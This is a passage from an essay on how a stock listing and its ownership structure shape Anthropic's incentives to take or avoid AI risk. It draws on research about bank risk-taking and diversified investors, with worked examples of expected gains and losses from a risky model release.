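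The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each would still have about $4 billion and a dollar incentive of $43 million, but nobody knows how such amounts affect a person's decisions. Someone with $4 billion may care much more about being the first to build a powerful AI system than about another billion. The pledge could encourage either caution or risk-taking, because a founder may want charities to receive as much as possible.

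The seven founders together now have 50.1% of the general vote but a claim on only about a tenth of the profits. The promised gifts would reduce that share to about a fiftieth without changing their votes. Laeven and Levine found no significant link between this kind of gap, between votes and share of profits, and risk at banks. But as the gap widens, the founders' financial interests will become a poorer guide to how they will vote.

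Employees' consent may decide whether the trust survives a serious conflict with the founders. Suppose an employee has $5 million of Anthropic shares, and the trust's directors block a release that would raise the share price by 6%. The employee misses out on a $300,000 gain. If many employees vote with the founders to overrule the trust, the trustees' lack of financial interest no longer protects anyone. But employees know more about the models than outside investors do, and they would be among the first to know if something had gone wrong. Some might vote for caution even if it cost them a lot of money.

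### What a listing may change

Falato and Scharfstein found that American banks took more risk after they became listed, mainly because of short-term pressure. Risk rose less at newly listed banks with more barriers to takeover. Part of the short-term pressure should be weaker at Anthropic, because its shareholders can't replace most of the board and nobody can take over the company against the founders' wishes.

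The share price still matters to a company that pays staff in shares and may need to raise more money. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private share sale, which covers the first year of its purchase commitments but only about an eighth of the total. If it has to sell more shares later, a low price will make raising money more expensive, so disappointing results in one quarter could affect how fast it releases its next model.

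OpenAI seems to be aware of such pressures. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but said it might wait, because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It did not say whether any of them concerned safety. Mowshowitz thinks that in its prospectus Anthropic already understates both the danger from AI and its willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal business.

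Investors could have demanded stronger voting rights before buying shares, but they have had little reason to. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on US technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. This helps explain why investors accept weak voting rights, but it doesn't show that weak rights raise returns, because the founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares.

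A listing also forces a lab to publish more about itself. In early October, loops complained that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust was secret and that outsiders couldn't be sure what limits it contained. The company's prospectus later that month revealed much more about who controls it. Investors can use such information to press for safety as well as profit, and so can regulators and the public.

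### Investors who own a little of everything

The best argument for trusting investors applies to those who own shares across most of the economy, such as pension funds and index funds. They would lose money on their other investments if a lab caused a disaster, so they should oppose risks that someone who owned shares only in the lab would welcome. The law professors John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon made this argument about large banks in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014). They argued that maximising a bank's share price can hurt most of its shareholders if the bank's failure damages the whole financial system.

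Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, including the lab in the earlier example. The fund's share of the owners' expected gain from the release is $330 million, and the release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster.

| Fall in the value of other companies in a disaster | Fund's expected gain on the lab | Fund's expected loss elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $330 million | $100 million | +$230 million |
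| $1,650 billion | $330 million | $330 million | 0 |
| $3,000 billion | $330 million | $600 million | −$270 million |

The fund should oppose the release if other companies would lose more than $1.65 trillion, a third of the total harm of $5 trillion. Whether they would lose that much depends on the kind of disaster. A collapse of the power grid would hurt nearly every company. But at $10 million a life, 500,000 deaths would also count as $5 trillion of harm, and share prices might hardly fall. US share prices passed their pre-pandemic record in August 2020, when the coronavirus was still killing large numbers of people. A fund that considers only its portfolio will therefore leave out much of the harm a disaster does.

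Such a fund might also approve of risk because AI makes other companies more productive. If a successful release added $50 billion to the value of the rest of the market, the fund's expected gain would increase by $490 million, turning the $270 million loss in the last row into a gain of $220 million.

Broad ownership should do more to slow a race between labs. In the earlier version of the example, holding back a model let rivals take $200 billion of the lab's value, so its owners would accept up to a 29% chance of disaster. An investor with equal stakes in all the labs doesn't mind which of them earns the $200 billion, so the highest chance of disaster that investor would accept falls back to 5.9%.

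Some large companies own stakes in more than one lab, but not all of them would gain from a slower race. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD bought Anthropic shares in November, and they sell more chips when every lab is trying to get ahead.

Becht and colleagues accept that long-term investors with shares across the economy could in theory take wider harms into account. They add that these investors often also hold a lot of debt, which gives them another reason to oppose risk-shifting. But pension funds and other investors usually leave decisions to asset managers, whose interests differ. If a manager's yearly fee is 0.1% of the fund's value, stopping the release in the last row of the table would save the fund $270 million on average but earn the manager only $270,000 more a year. Competing funds with the same shares would benefit just as much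 without doing the work.

Fund managers also tend to lose customers when they do worse than other managers, rather than when everyone loses together. This gives them a reason to hold AI shares during a boom, because avoiding them would immediately leave them behind other managers, while a disaster would hurt the others about as badly.

The record before 2008 is discouraging. Many institutions held shares in both banks and companies that the crisis later damaged, so they had the motive that Armour and Gordon describe. Yet Erkens and colleagues found more risk at financial firms with more institutional ownership, and Pathan and colleagues found that even long-term institutional ownership was associated with only slightly lower risk.

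These institutions may have failed to act because they didn't see the crisis coming. If so, better-informed owners might do better with AI. Anthropic has warned its investors of a possible catastrophe, so they can't say they didn't know of the danger. But even an asset manager who took the warning seriously and bought every Class A share on the market could not outvote the founders.
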